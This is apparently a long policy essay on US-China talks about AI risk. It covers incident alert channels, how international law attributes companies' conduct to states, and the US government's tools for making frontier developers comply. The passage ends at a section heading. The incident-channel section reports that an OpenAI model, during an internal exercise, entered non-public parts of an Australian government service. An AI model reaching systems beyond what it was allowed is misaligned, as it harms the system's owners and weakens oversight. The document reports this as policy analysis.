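# Private AI developers and government talks on strategic stability

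## Why government talks about AI depend on private companies

Since 2024 the governments of the United States and China have held official talks about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers and diplomats conduct these talks, but companies build, own and run nearly all of the systems under discussion. In the United States the leading companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. When a government makes a promise about frontier AI, it is mostly promising what these developers will do.

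*Strategic stability*, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. A country has a reason to fire its missiles early if it fears losing them in a surprise attack, and to build more if it sees its rival pulling ahead. AI could undermine stability in either way. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, worry in particular about leaders who believe that AI has given them a brief advantage they should use while it lasts.

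The usual remedy is *arms control*, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe as the branch of diplomacy that limits certain weapons to make war less likely and less damaging. They classify exchanges of information separately, as confidence-building measures. An older, broader definition, which goes back to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, covers both agreed limits and exchanges of information between states that reduce the risk or damage of war. The broader definition suits AI better for now, since the United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other.

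In 2026 the two governments also began to use "strategic stability" in a much looser sense. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the presidents agreed in November to draw up an action plan for it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), then lists matters including trade, drug control and the repatriation of illegal immigrants. The phrase in a communiqué therefore does not necessarily refer to weapons.

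### Who owned the weapons, and who owns the models

Private companies helped build the American nuclear arsenal from the start. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford during the Second World War. Western Electric, an arm of AT&T, managed the Sandia weapons laboratory for more than forty years, and Lockheed built the Navy's Polaris and Trident missiles. All of them worked to government order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, and contractors operated those plants. Many contractors lobbied for bigger programmes, but they could not sell warheads abroad or decide when to put them into service. When a president agreed to retire warheads, the armed forces that held them carried out the order.

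Frontier AI developers own their models, raise money from investors, choose when to release, sell to customers around the world and decide whom to refuse. Semafor reported in May 2026, citing The New York Times, that Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. A government would have made that kind of decision about nuclear technology. Shaw and colleagues point out that decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Developers can also change security conditions faster than states can write rules for them.

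Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew the same contrast in 2023, and Fujimoto and Benz borrow it and two others from them. One is that AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large plants. The other is that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while an AI model may be out of date before negotiators finish a text about it. The contrast between physical and digital has weakened because training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, though the finished model is still a file that someone can copy.

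The distinction between contractor and owner is not always clear. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to use frontier models for military purposes. In that role, a developer is much like the old nuclear supplier, because the military customer can write its terms into the contract. But the same company sells much the same model to the public, and a defence contract does not cover those sales. This also makes it hard to limit an agreement to "military AI" without affecting commerce. Military and civilian uses of AI are difficult to tell apart, and the technology is deeply integrated into both. Shaw and colleagues cite work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that states struggle to agree on restraint under these conditions.

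### Promises that a government cannot keep

The political scientist Robert Putnam described the general problem as a "two-level game" in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A negotiator bargains with a foreign counterpart and, at the same time, with people at home who can block the deal, such as legislators, ministries and interest groups. Putnam called the range of deals that the people at home would accept the "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

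To ratify New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the Obama administration had to bargain at home as well as with Russia. It needed the votes of two thirds of the senators, and to win them it committed about $85 billion over ten years to the nuclear weapons complex. Once the Senate had consented, the government could carry out the treaty with forces it owned.

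Putnam also separated two ways of breaking an agreement. *Voluntary defection* is cheating by a government that could keep its word but decides it will gain more by breaking it. *Involuntary defection* happens when a government means to keep its word but cannot deliver at home. Failed ratification is the standard example, though Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect. One of his examples is a debtor government that agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and then finds that its labour unions will not cooperate. The unions never had a vote on the deal, but they can still make it fail by refusing to do their part. A frontier developer can make an AI agreement fail in the same way.

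A government's ability to warn another country about an AI incident can depend on how quickly a company reports it. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose the service had been Chinese and Washington had already promised to warn Beijing promptly of serious incidents. If the company's engineers had logged the event as a bug and told the U.S. government three weeks later, the United States would have broken its promise without any American official deciding to do so.

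The Chinese government may have found the intrusion in its own server logs, but it would have no easy way to tell whether the US government had been unaware of it or had known and kept quiet. Putnam saw this difficulty too, noting that a government that cheats has good reason to claim it was unable to comply. If a country's companies are unreliable, the other side will therefore discount its officials' promises even when those officials are honest.

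Companies can also want more from a deal than their governments do. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that before the September 2026 talks, AI chief executives were calling for the United States and China to coordinate on safety standards, while the Trump administration flatly rejected industry calls to slow development. China's foreign ministry pushed back against the same calls and warned against "fear-mongering". At that point, the two governments were at least as much of an obstacle to a broad agreement as the firms were. Still, a company that supports standards in general may reject a particular duty when it costs money or delays a release.

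### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The bilateral talks matter more because the established nuclear forums are working poorly. New START, which never bound China, expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a consensus document, and negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft. Shaw and colleagues, who describe both failures, say the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris moved faster, but at a more general level where nuclear questions can easily be overlooked.

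American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold the previous November. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, set up no channel and announced no date for a second round, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

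In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in their accounts of the meeting, but neither described a way to check it. This promise is easier for a government to keep than most promises about AI, because the launch decision belongs to the state. Companies do supply parts of the supporting systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to link military command networks with the help of AI, which relies on industry partners and is meant to include nuclear command and communications. In that programme, however, the companies work under the Pentagon's direction, much as DuPont worked under the government's at Hanford.

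In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). Only the US side announced this protocol, and six months later Bessent still described an exchange of best practices as something he expected.

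Achieving its purpose would also fall almost entirely to companies, which guard the models against theft, screen customers, and decide whether to release *open-weight models*. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no one can recall them after release. Before the September talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover both open- and closed-weight models.

US senators were divided over an AI dialogue with China, though not along party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican, favoured one and Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to it. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared intellectual property theft.

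On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

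Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, wrote that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Stanciuc added that Greer had kept the talks off export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen. Citing the newspaper Nikkei, Stanciuc also wrote that the American side had intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government has announced that the laboratories agreed.

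China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using that mechanism put trade officials, rather than arms control or defence officials, in charge of a subject that concerns all three.

Acceptance came within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares the two official texts, which differ only in vocabulary and timing. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and puts the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and puts the exchange "in" November. The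 White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new name. If so, the difference may be cosmetic, though a lawyer could still ask whether an "SI incident" includes serious damage done by a modest model.

According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios immediately said that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. The United States and China agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments have not said which channel they would use to report that a company's AI agent had broken into a military network.

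In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement did not list these American expectations. Companies do this pre-release testing, or allow others to do it, on models that no government owns.

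Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear, because in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, a much smaller set. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

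Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The clearest commitments so far, those of Lima and Shenzhen, both concern armed forces that the two presidents command, while the promises that depend on companies still lack detail.

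### The unfinished alert channel

An *incident alert channel* is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. A close model is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The agreement specified what would trigger a warning and, in effect, who would send it, because each government held its own weapons and would normally be the first to know if something went wrong with one.

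An AI alert has to go through more steps. Someone at a company has to notice that a model has done something dangerous, judge that it is serious, and report it to a government office that will accept the report. Only then can officials decide whether the event meets the threshold and send a warning, which their counterparts must recognize as a warning rather than a threat or a trick. The governments control the later steps. The September announcements created the line between the two capitals but did not cover the steps that come before a warning is sent.

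Even the governmental steps are mostly undefined. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had spoken only of "serious" incidents, and the September proposal covered those that could affect national security. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

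According to a summary of Bessent's speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each nation would alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". The American models that matter here belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors. Neither government has explained, in connection with the channel, whether those companies would have to report an incident, to which office, or how fast. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

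## Deciding which state answers for which company

Under the plan Bessent described in November 2026, each nation would warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". A treaty based on that plan would need a rule for what makes a model American or Chinese, because the company that trained it may have its registered office in one country, its main shareholders in another and its rented chips in a third.

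The drafter has to choose what the rules cover, which could be certain companies, models or sites. The drafter then has to choose what each government promises about them, from a guaranteed outcome to a statement of good intentions.

### Companies, models or places

A rule can apply to a company because of its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for American law in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rule can then cover all of the company's risky activities, including how it guards algorithmic secrets, screens new staff and uses a model internally. American regulators already vary many financial firms' obligations by size, partly because financial products change quickly.

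A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The spending test would be harder to apply in a treaty, because a foreign government cannot audit the research budget of a privately held Chinese company, and a billion dollars buys different amounts of engineering in Hangzhou and San Francisco. Two governments could avoid the problem by naming the covered companies in an annex and revising the list every year.

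The spending test misses small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer.

A rule can instead apply to a model, usually based on how much computation was used to train it. California's SB 1047 initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic additions and multiplications), and was later amended to also require a training cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of its strength came from extra computation when answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

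Open-weight models can also fall below California's compute threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of that threshold. The model's release in January 2025 set off a sharp fall in American stocks.

The count depends on whether it includes the computation a developer uses when one model generates training data for another, and on whether a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that US states would answer these questions differently, so that a model covered in one state would not be covered in another. Regulators in Washington and Beijing could differ in the same way, and each side might mistake the other's counting method for cheating.

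A drafter could skip the proxy and cover any model with a stated dangerous ability. That would give developers a reason not to look for the ability. A model's abilities are also hardest to judge during training, when some of the risks arise.

The third option is to regulate places, which in practice means data centres. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine this with compute thresholds in a draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.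 Anyone attempting a forbidden run in a reasonable time would therefore need a site large enough for inspectors to find.

A site rule covers a start-up that rents a large cluster for a month, which a spending rule would miss. But the host government may not know who the tenant is. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents in which at least eleven organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. Control of the site also doesn't extend to the finished model once its file is moved elsewhere. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

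None of these rules reliably covers a small team that downloads an open-weight model and trains away its safeguards on a handful of chips, because the team spends little, adds little computation and needs no special site. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention strict rules on possessing and using powerful models, but they see serious risks to personal liberty and doubt that such rules would work without close international coordination. The practical time to intervene is earlier, when the original developer decides whether to publish the model. An agreement meant to cover open-weight models needs a rule about that decision, though the rule would not affect models already in circulation.

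What an agreement covers also affects which government is responsible. A company is registered in a state and a data centre stands on a state's territory, while a model has no nationality and copies of it can be stored on servers in ten countries at once. A compute or capability threshold can identify the models that matter, but the agreement must still link each one to a company or a site before any government can be held to a promise.

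### Why a company's act is not normally the state's act

Even when a company's home state is obvious, the company's conduct alone does not put that state in breach of a treaty. The legal rules of *attribution* determine when a person's or company's act counts as the act of a state. The standard statement of these rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drawn up by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom.

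Under these articles, a state commits a breach when conduct is attributable to it and violates one of its obligations. States answer for their own organs and agents, but not for all their nationals or all the companies registered with them. This ties a government's responsibility to its own conduct and recognises that private people act for themselves.

Article 4 covers organs of the state, which include legislatures, courts and local authorities as well as ministries. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to try to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and said the governor of Arizona was obliged to act in line with that duty. By the same reasoning, a decision by a Californian AI regulator would be an act of the United States. OpenAI and DeepSeek are not organs of any state, so Article 4 does not cover their conduct.

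Article 5 covers private bodies only while they are exercising governmental authority granted by national law. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state, but its ticket sales are not. A licence to train a model would not bring a developer under this article, because permission to do business is not a grant of public power. The article would apply if a government let one company inspect or license its competitors on the state's behalf.

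Under article 8 a state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is Nicaragua's claim against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the US government financed and equipped in the 1980s. The ICJ found in 1986 that the rebels' heavy dependence on American support did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels committed abuses. In 1999 the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, though they were deciding what kind of war it was, not whether a state was responsible.

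A developer could easily meet the test in article 8 when it runs a model inside a military operation on the Pentagon's orders, but not when it sells subscriptions. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which handled disputes after the 1979 revolution, declined to attribute a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. On that reasoning, a Chinese state fund's stake in an AI laboratory would not by itself make the laboratory's releases acts of China, but a particular release would count as one if evidence showed that officials had used the stake to bring it about. Informal guidance from a ministry to a company is itself an act of the state, so a government that had promised not to encourage publication could breach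 that promise by quietly suggesting that a company publish.

Article 11 deals with private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Iran was nevertheless in breach from the first day because it owed the United States a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing.

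Most treaties about private conduct are based on that reasoning. Under them, a state is responsible for its own failure to deal with a company's act, but not for the act itself. The International Law Commission also allows for special rules between states, so a government can accept more responsibility for companies than the general law imposes.

### Four ways to write the promise

In law, a state breaches an *obligation of result* whenever the promised outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. A *due diligence obligation* requires a state to make serious efforts to prevent private conduct, and the state breaches it through lack of effort, not merely because harm occurred. The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to an obligation of result, since each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. They chose strong wording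 because they think even one failure could be fatal.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 settled a disagreement much like one that could arise over AI. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted companies to be allowed as well. The compromise allowed companies to operate there if a state answered for them. Governments bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental bodies, and must ensure that these activities comply with the treaty. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

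Many space lawyers read the opening words to mean that a company's violation is the state's own, even if officials were careful. Others think the words mainly require the state to license and supervise companies. The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor "the appropriate State", so national laws have had to supply the detail. American launch law uses all three possible links. It covers launches from American territory, launches abroad by American companies, and some launches by foreign companies that Americans control.

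Supervision can still fail. In January 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after US regulators had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 in a settlement with the regulators. By then the satellites were already in orbit, much as a published model would already be on other people's computers by the time a regulator penalised its developer.

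The law of deep-sea mining is less strict on governments. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, legally called "the Area", needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand inhabitants, was sponsoring such a company and feared that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. Its concern led to a request for an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), whose Seabed Disputes Chamber responded with *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

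The treaty makes sponsoring states responsible "to ensure" that their contractors comply. The judges held that this is a duty "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", not a guarantee of compliance. A state has to pass suitable laws, monitor the operators and enforce the rules with some vigilance. The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and measures that were once diligent enough may become inadequate as scientific knowledge advances. For AI, that could mean a testing regime adequate for one generation of models would not be enough for the next.

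A sponsoring state is not liable for damage if it adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably appropriate for securing its contractor's compliance. If it did not, a claimant must still show that the state's failure caused the damage. ITLOS rejected the argument that states should be liable without fault. A victim may therefore get nothing if the state was diligent and the contractor cannot pay.

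Sponsoring states also have some direct duties, whatever their contractors do. For instance, they must take precautions when the science is uncertain and ensure that victims of pollution can seek compensation. The judges declined to set a softer general standard for developing countries, because companies would then register wherever the rules were weakest. They called such places sponsoring states "of convenience", after the flags of convenience that shipowners use. An AI agreement with few parties would likewise encourage companies to register where the rules were weakest.

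Weapons treaties usually oblige governments to legislate. Under article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each party must take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Each party must also apply those penalties to its citizens abroad, but it does not have to apply them to its companies abroad. If an AI treaty copied this clause without adding companies, it would leave foreign branches and subsidiaries to the countries where they operate.

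An *implementing law* turns a treaty promise into duties for people and companies. Passing one is an obligation of result, and outsiders can check whether a state has done so by reading its statutes. It is much harder for them to see how the police and regulators then apply the law.

A political statement, such as the Lima affirmation on nuclear weapons, creates no legal obligation. It can still bind companies if governments write it into national law. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987, is not a treaty, but its members apply its guidelines through their export licensing laws, and an exporter who breaks those laws can go to prison. Governments can agree on a statement quickly and without a Senate vote, but if one side breaks its promise, the other has no legal claim.

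### One release and three states

Suppose states A, B and C have agreed that nobody should publish the weights of models able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A company has its registered office and its managers in A. Investors in B own most of its shares and appoint its board. The company trains its models in a rented data centre in C. Its managers order the release of such a model, and the servers in C upload the weights to a public website. No government ordered the release or knew about it in advance.

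The three governments had prepared differently. A had made publication a crime, licensed the company and audited it twice a year, but the managers deceived the auditors. B had passed no law on the subject. C had made publication a crime too, but had never inspected a data centre.

| Form of the promise | A: registered office | B: owners | C: data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No party shall release such models" | No breach | No breach | No breach |
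| Outer Space Treaty wording, strict reading | Breach | Disputed | Probable breach |
| Seabed wording, with A and B as sponsors | No breach | Breach | No duty |
| Duty to pass criminal laws | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Political statement | No legal breach | No legal breach | No legal breach |

A ban addressed only to the parties does not cover the release, because none of the parties carried it out. The managers were not organs of a state, did not exercise public powers and did not follow a government's instructions. A state fund among B's shareholders would not change this, so long as the fund played no part in the release. But if A's president called the release a national triumph and ordered prosecutors to leave the website alone, A might well have adopted the act as its own, which could put it in breach of even the weakest binding text.

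The space wording is harsh on A, whose officials did nearly everything anyone could ask. A would reply that the upload took place in C, and C would reply that it had only rented floor space to a company that A had licensed. B could argue that owning shares is not an activity. The International Law Commission notes that several states can be responsible for the same event and that each answers for its own obligations, so one government's breach would not excuse another's. The drafter can prevent much of this dispute by defining "national activities" and naming the government that must license each company.

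Under the rules for seabed mining, both a company's state of nationality and the state whose nationals control it must sponsor it. Under the same rule for AI, A and B would both have had to sponsor the company before it began training. A would not be liable, because it made serious efforts. B would be in breach, because it passed no law. To collect compensation from B, a victim would have to show that a law in B would have stopped the release, and B would argue that managers who lied to A's auditors would have lied to B's as well. If A had also been lax, ITLOS would allow a victim to claim the whole amount from either sponsor.

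C escapes responsibility because the seabed mining rules cover an area that belongs to no state, so they place no duty on a host government. AI data centres always have a host government, so a copy of the seabed clause needs an additional duty for the state where the training or the upload takes place. C would then be in breach because it never inspected.

If the promise is only to pass criminal laws, B broke it by missing its deadline to legislate, perhaps years before the release. A and C formally kept the promise. Prosecutors in either country could charge the managers, which may deter the next company but would not recover the released weights. The promise's legal form also has little effect on how quickly governments respond. If the three governments want the first warning within hours, they need a separate duty to report.

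Washington and Beijing would each want a strict guarantee about the other's companies but fear giving one about their own. They could more easily give firm guarantees about acts that officials perform themselves, such as passing a law, refusing a licence or sending an alert by a deadline. For the conduct of companies, a duty to ensure is more realistic, provided the text lists what diligence includes. Without such a list, C could plausibly claim that its unenforced criminal law was enough.

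### The objection that nobody can count AI

Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI is a general-purpose capability with nothing comparable to count. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design, and an inspector would find the same inventory in each case. They write that chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are what matter in the competition, and they consider none of these suitable for inspections or ceilings. They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.

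They are right about weights, which anyone can copy without removing the original. They are less convincing about hardware, because they also recommend strict export controls on chips and chipmaking tools, which require officials to know where the chips go. Their examples of smuggling and cloud access show that current tracking is poor, but they don't show that a large data centre is impossible to find. However, export controls can do some good even if some people evade them, whereas a limit on training may fail if a single hidden site escapes it.

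Many security agreements impose duties without capping anything. The parties to the Outer Space Treaty promised to authorise and supervise private operators, but did not limit the number of private satellites. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, which did not require counting warheads. Governments could similarly promise to license every developer on an agreed list, to require tests before release, and to report serious incidents within a day. An inspector checking those promises would look for laws, licences, test records and time-stamped messages, and would not need to know what somebody used a model for at a particular time.

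This reply does not answer Dodge and Hochberg's other argument. They expect China to sign and cheat while American courts hold American companies to the agreement. Promises of supervision are particularly vulnerable to such cheating, because a government can publicly license a laboratory and privately tell it to carry on. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how serious cheating can be. It bans whole categories of weapon rather than setting numerical limits, and its parties agreed on no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, then built a vast secret weapons programme, part of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until defectors described it, beginning in 1989.

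That history is a reason to prefer duties that the other side can see being carried out. American officials can read a new Chinese licensing rule within days of its publication and record whether an alert arrived on time, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether an inspector ever visited a laboratory.

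## Checking whether a government can make its own companies comply

A government that promises to license developers or send alerts on time needs power over companies that may not want to help. Anyone judging an American promise has to ask what law supports each tool for making companies comply, how fast it works, whom it covers and where it fails. In 2026 the US government used nearly every such tool it had on its frontier developers, from quiet requests to an order that took two models offline worldwide, so there is now a record to judge.

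### Asking

An official can make an informal request in an afternoon and needs no legal basis for it. The request works if the company is willing to cooperate, but the company can refuse, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has.

The most public example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Nobody can sue over the accord, which makes it the domestic counterpart of a political statement between governments.

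A less public request concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and military messages. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They reported this to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

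VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. A day later, a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused. Google had slowed the research almost to a halt in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The companies' own account differs in tone. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods. They defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate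 work will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and they announced no pause. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can suspend one line of work while defending the field. But a foreign government trying to confirm the pause would have only anonymous sources as evidence.

The NSA is now considering firmer rules. Reuters' sources said these could include security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can ask models to do, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case".

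### The voluntary order of June 2026

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can organise the government's own work, but it cannot create new duties for companies unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on 2 June 2026 and invokes no particular statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order's scheme therefore had to be voluntary, because courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory one.

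Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. Officials had planned on 90 days. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance and creates no rights enforceable in court.

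The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or specify how long access may stay limited to such partners. The 30 days run before release to those partners, not before release to the public, so access to a model could in principle stay limited to them indefinitely.

The order covers less than its title suggests if a government uses it to carry out an international promise. It tests for hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Its access period depends on a planned release, so a model that a company uses only internally might never enter the process. The order also does not require companies to report incidents.

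Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In practice, the government seems to exercise more control than the text provides for. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

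### How export controls took two models offline

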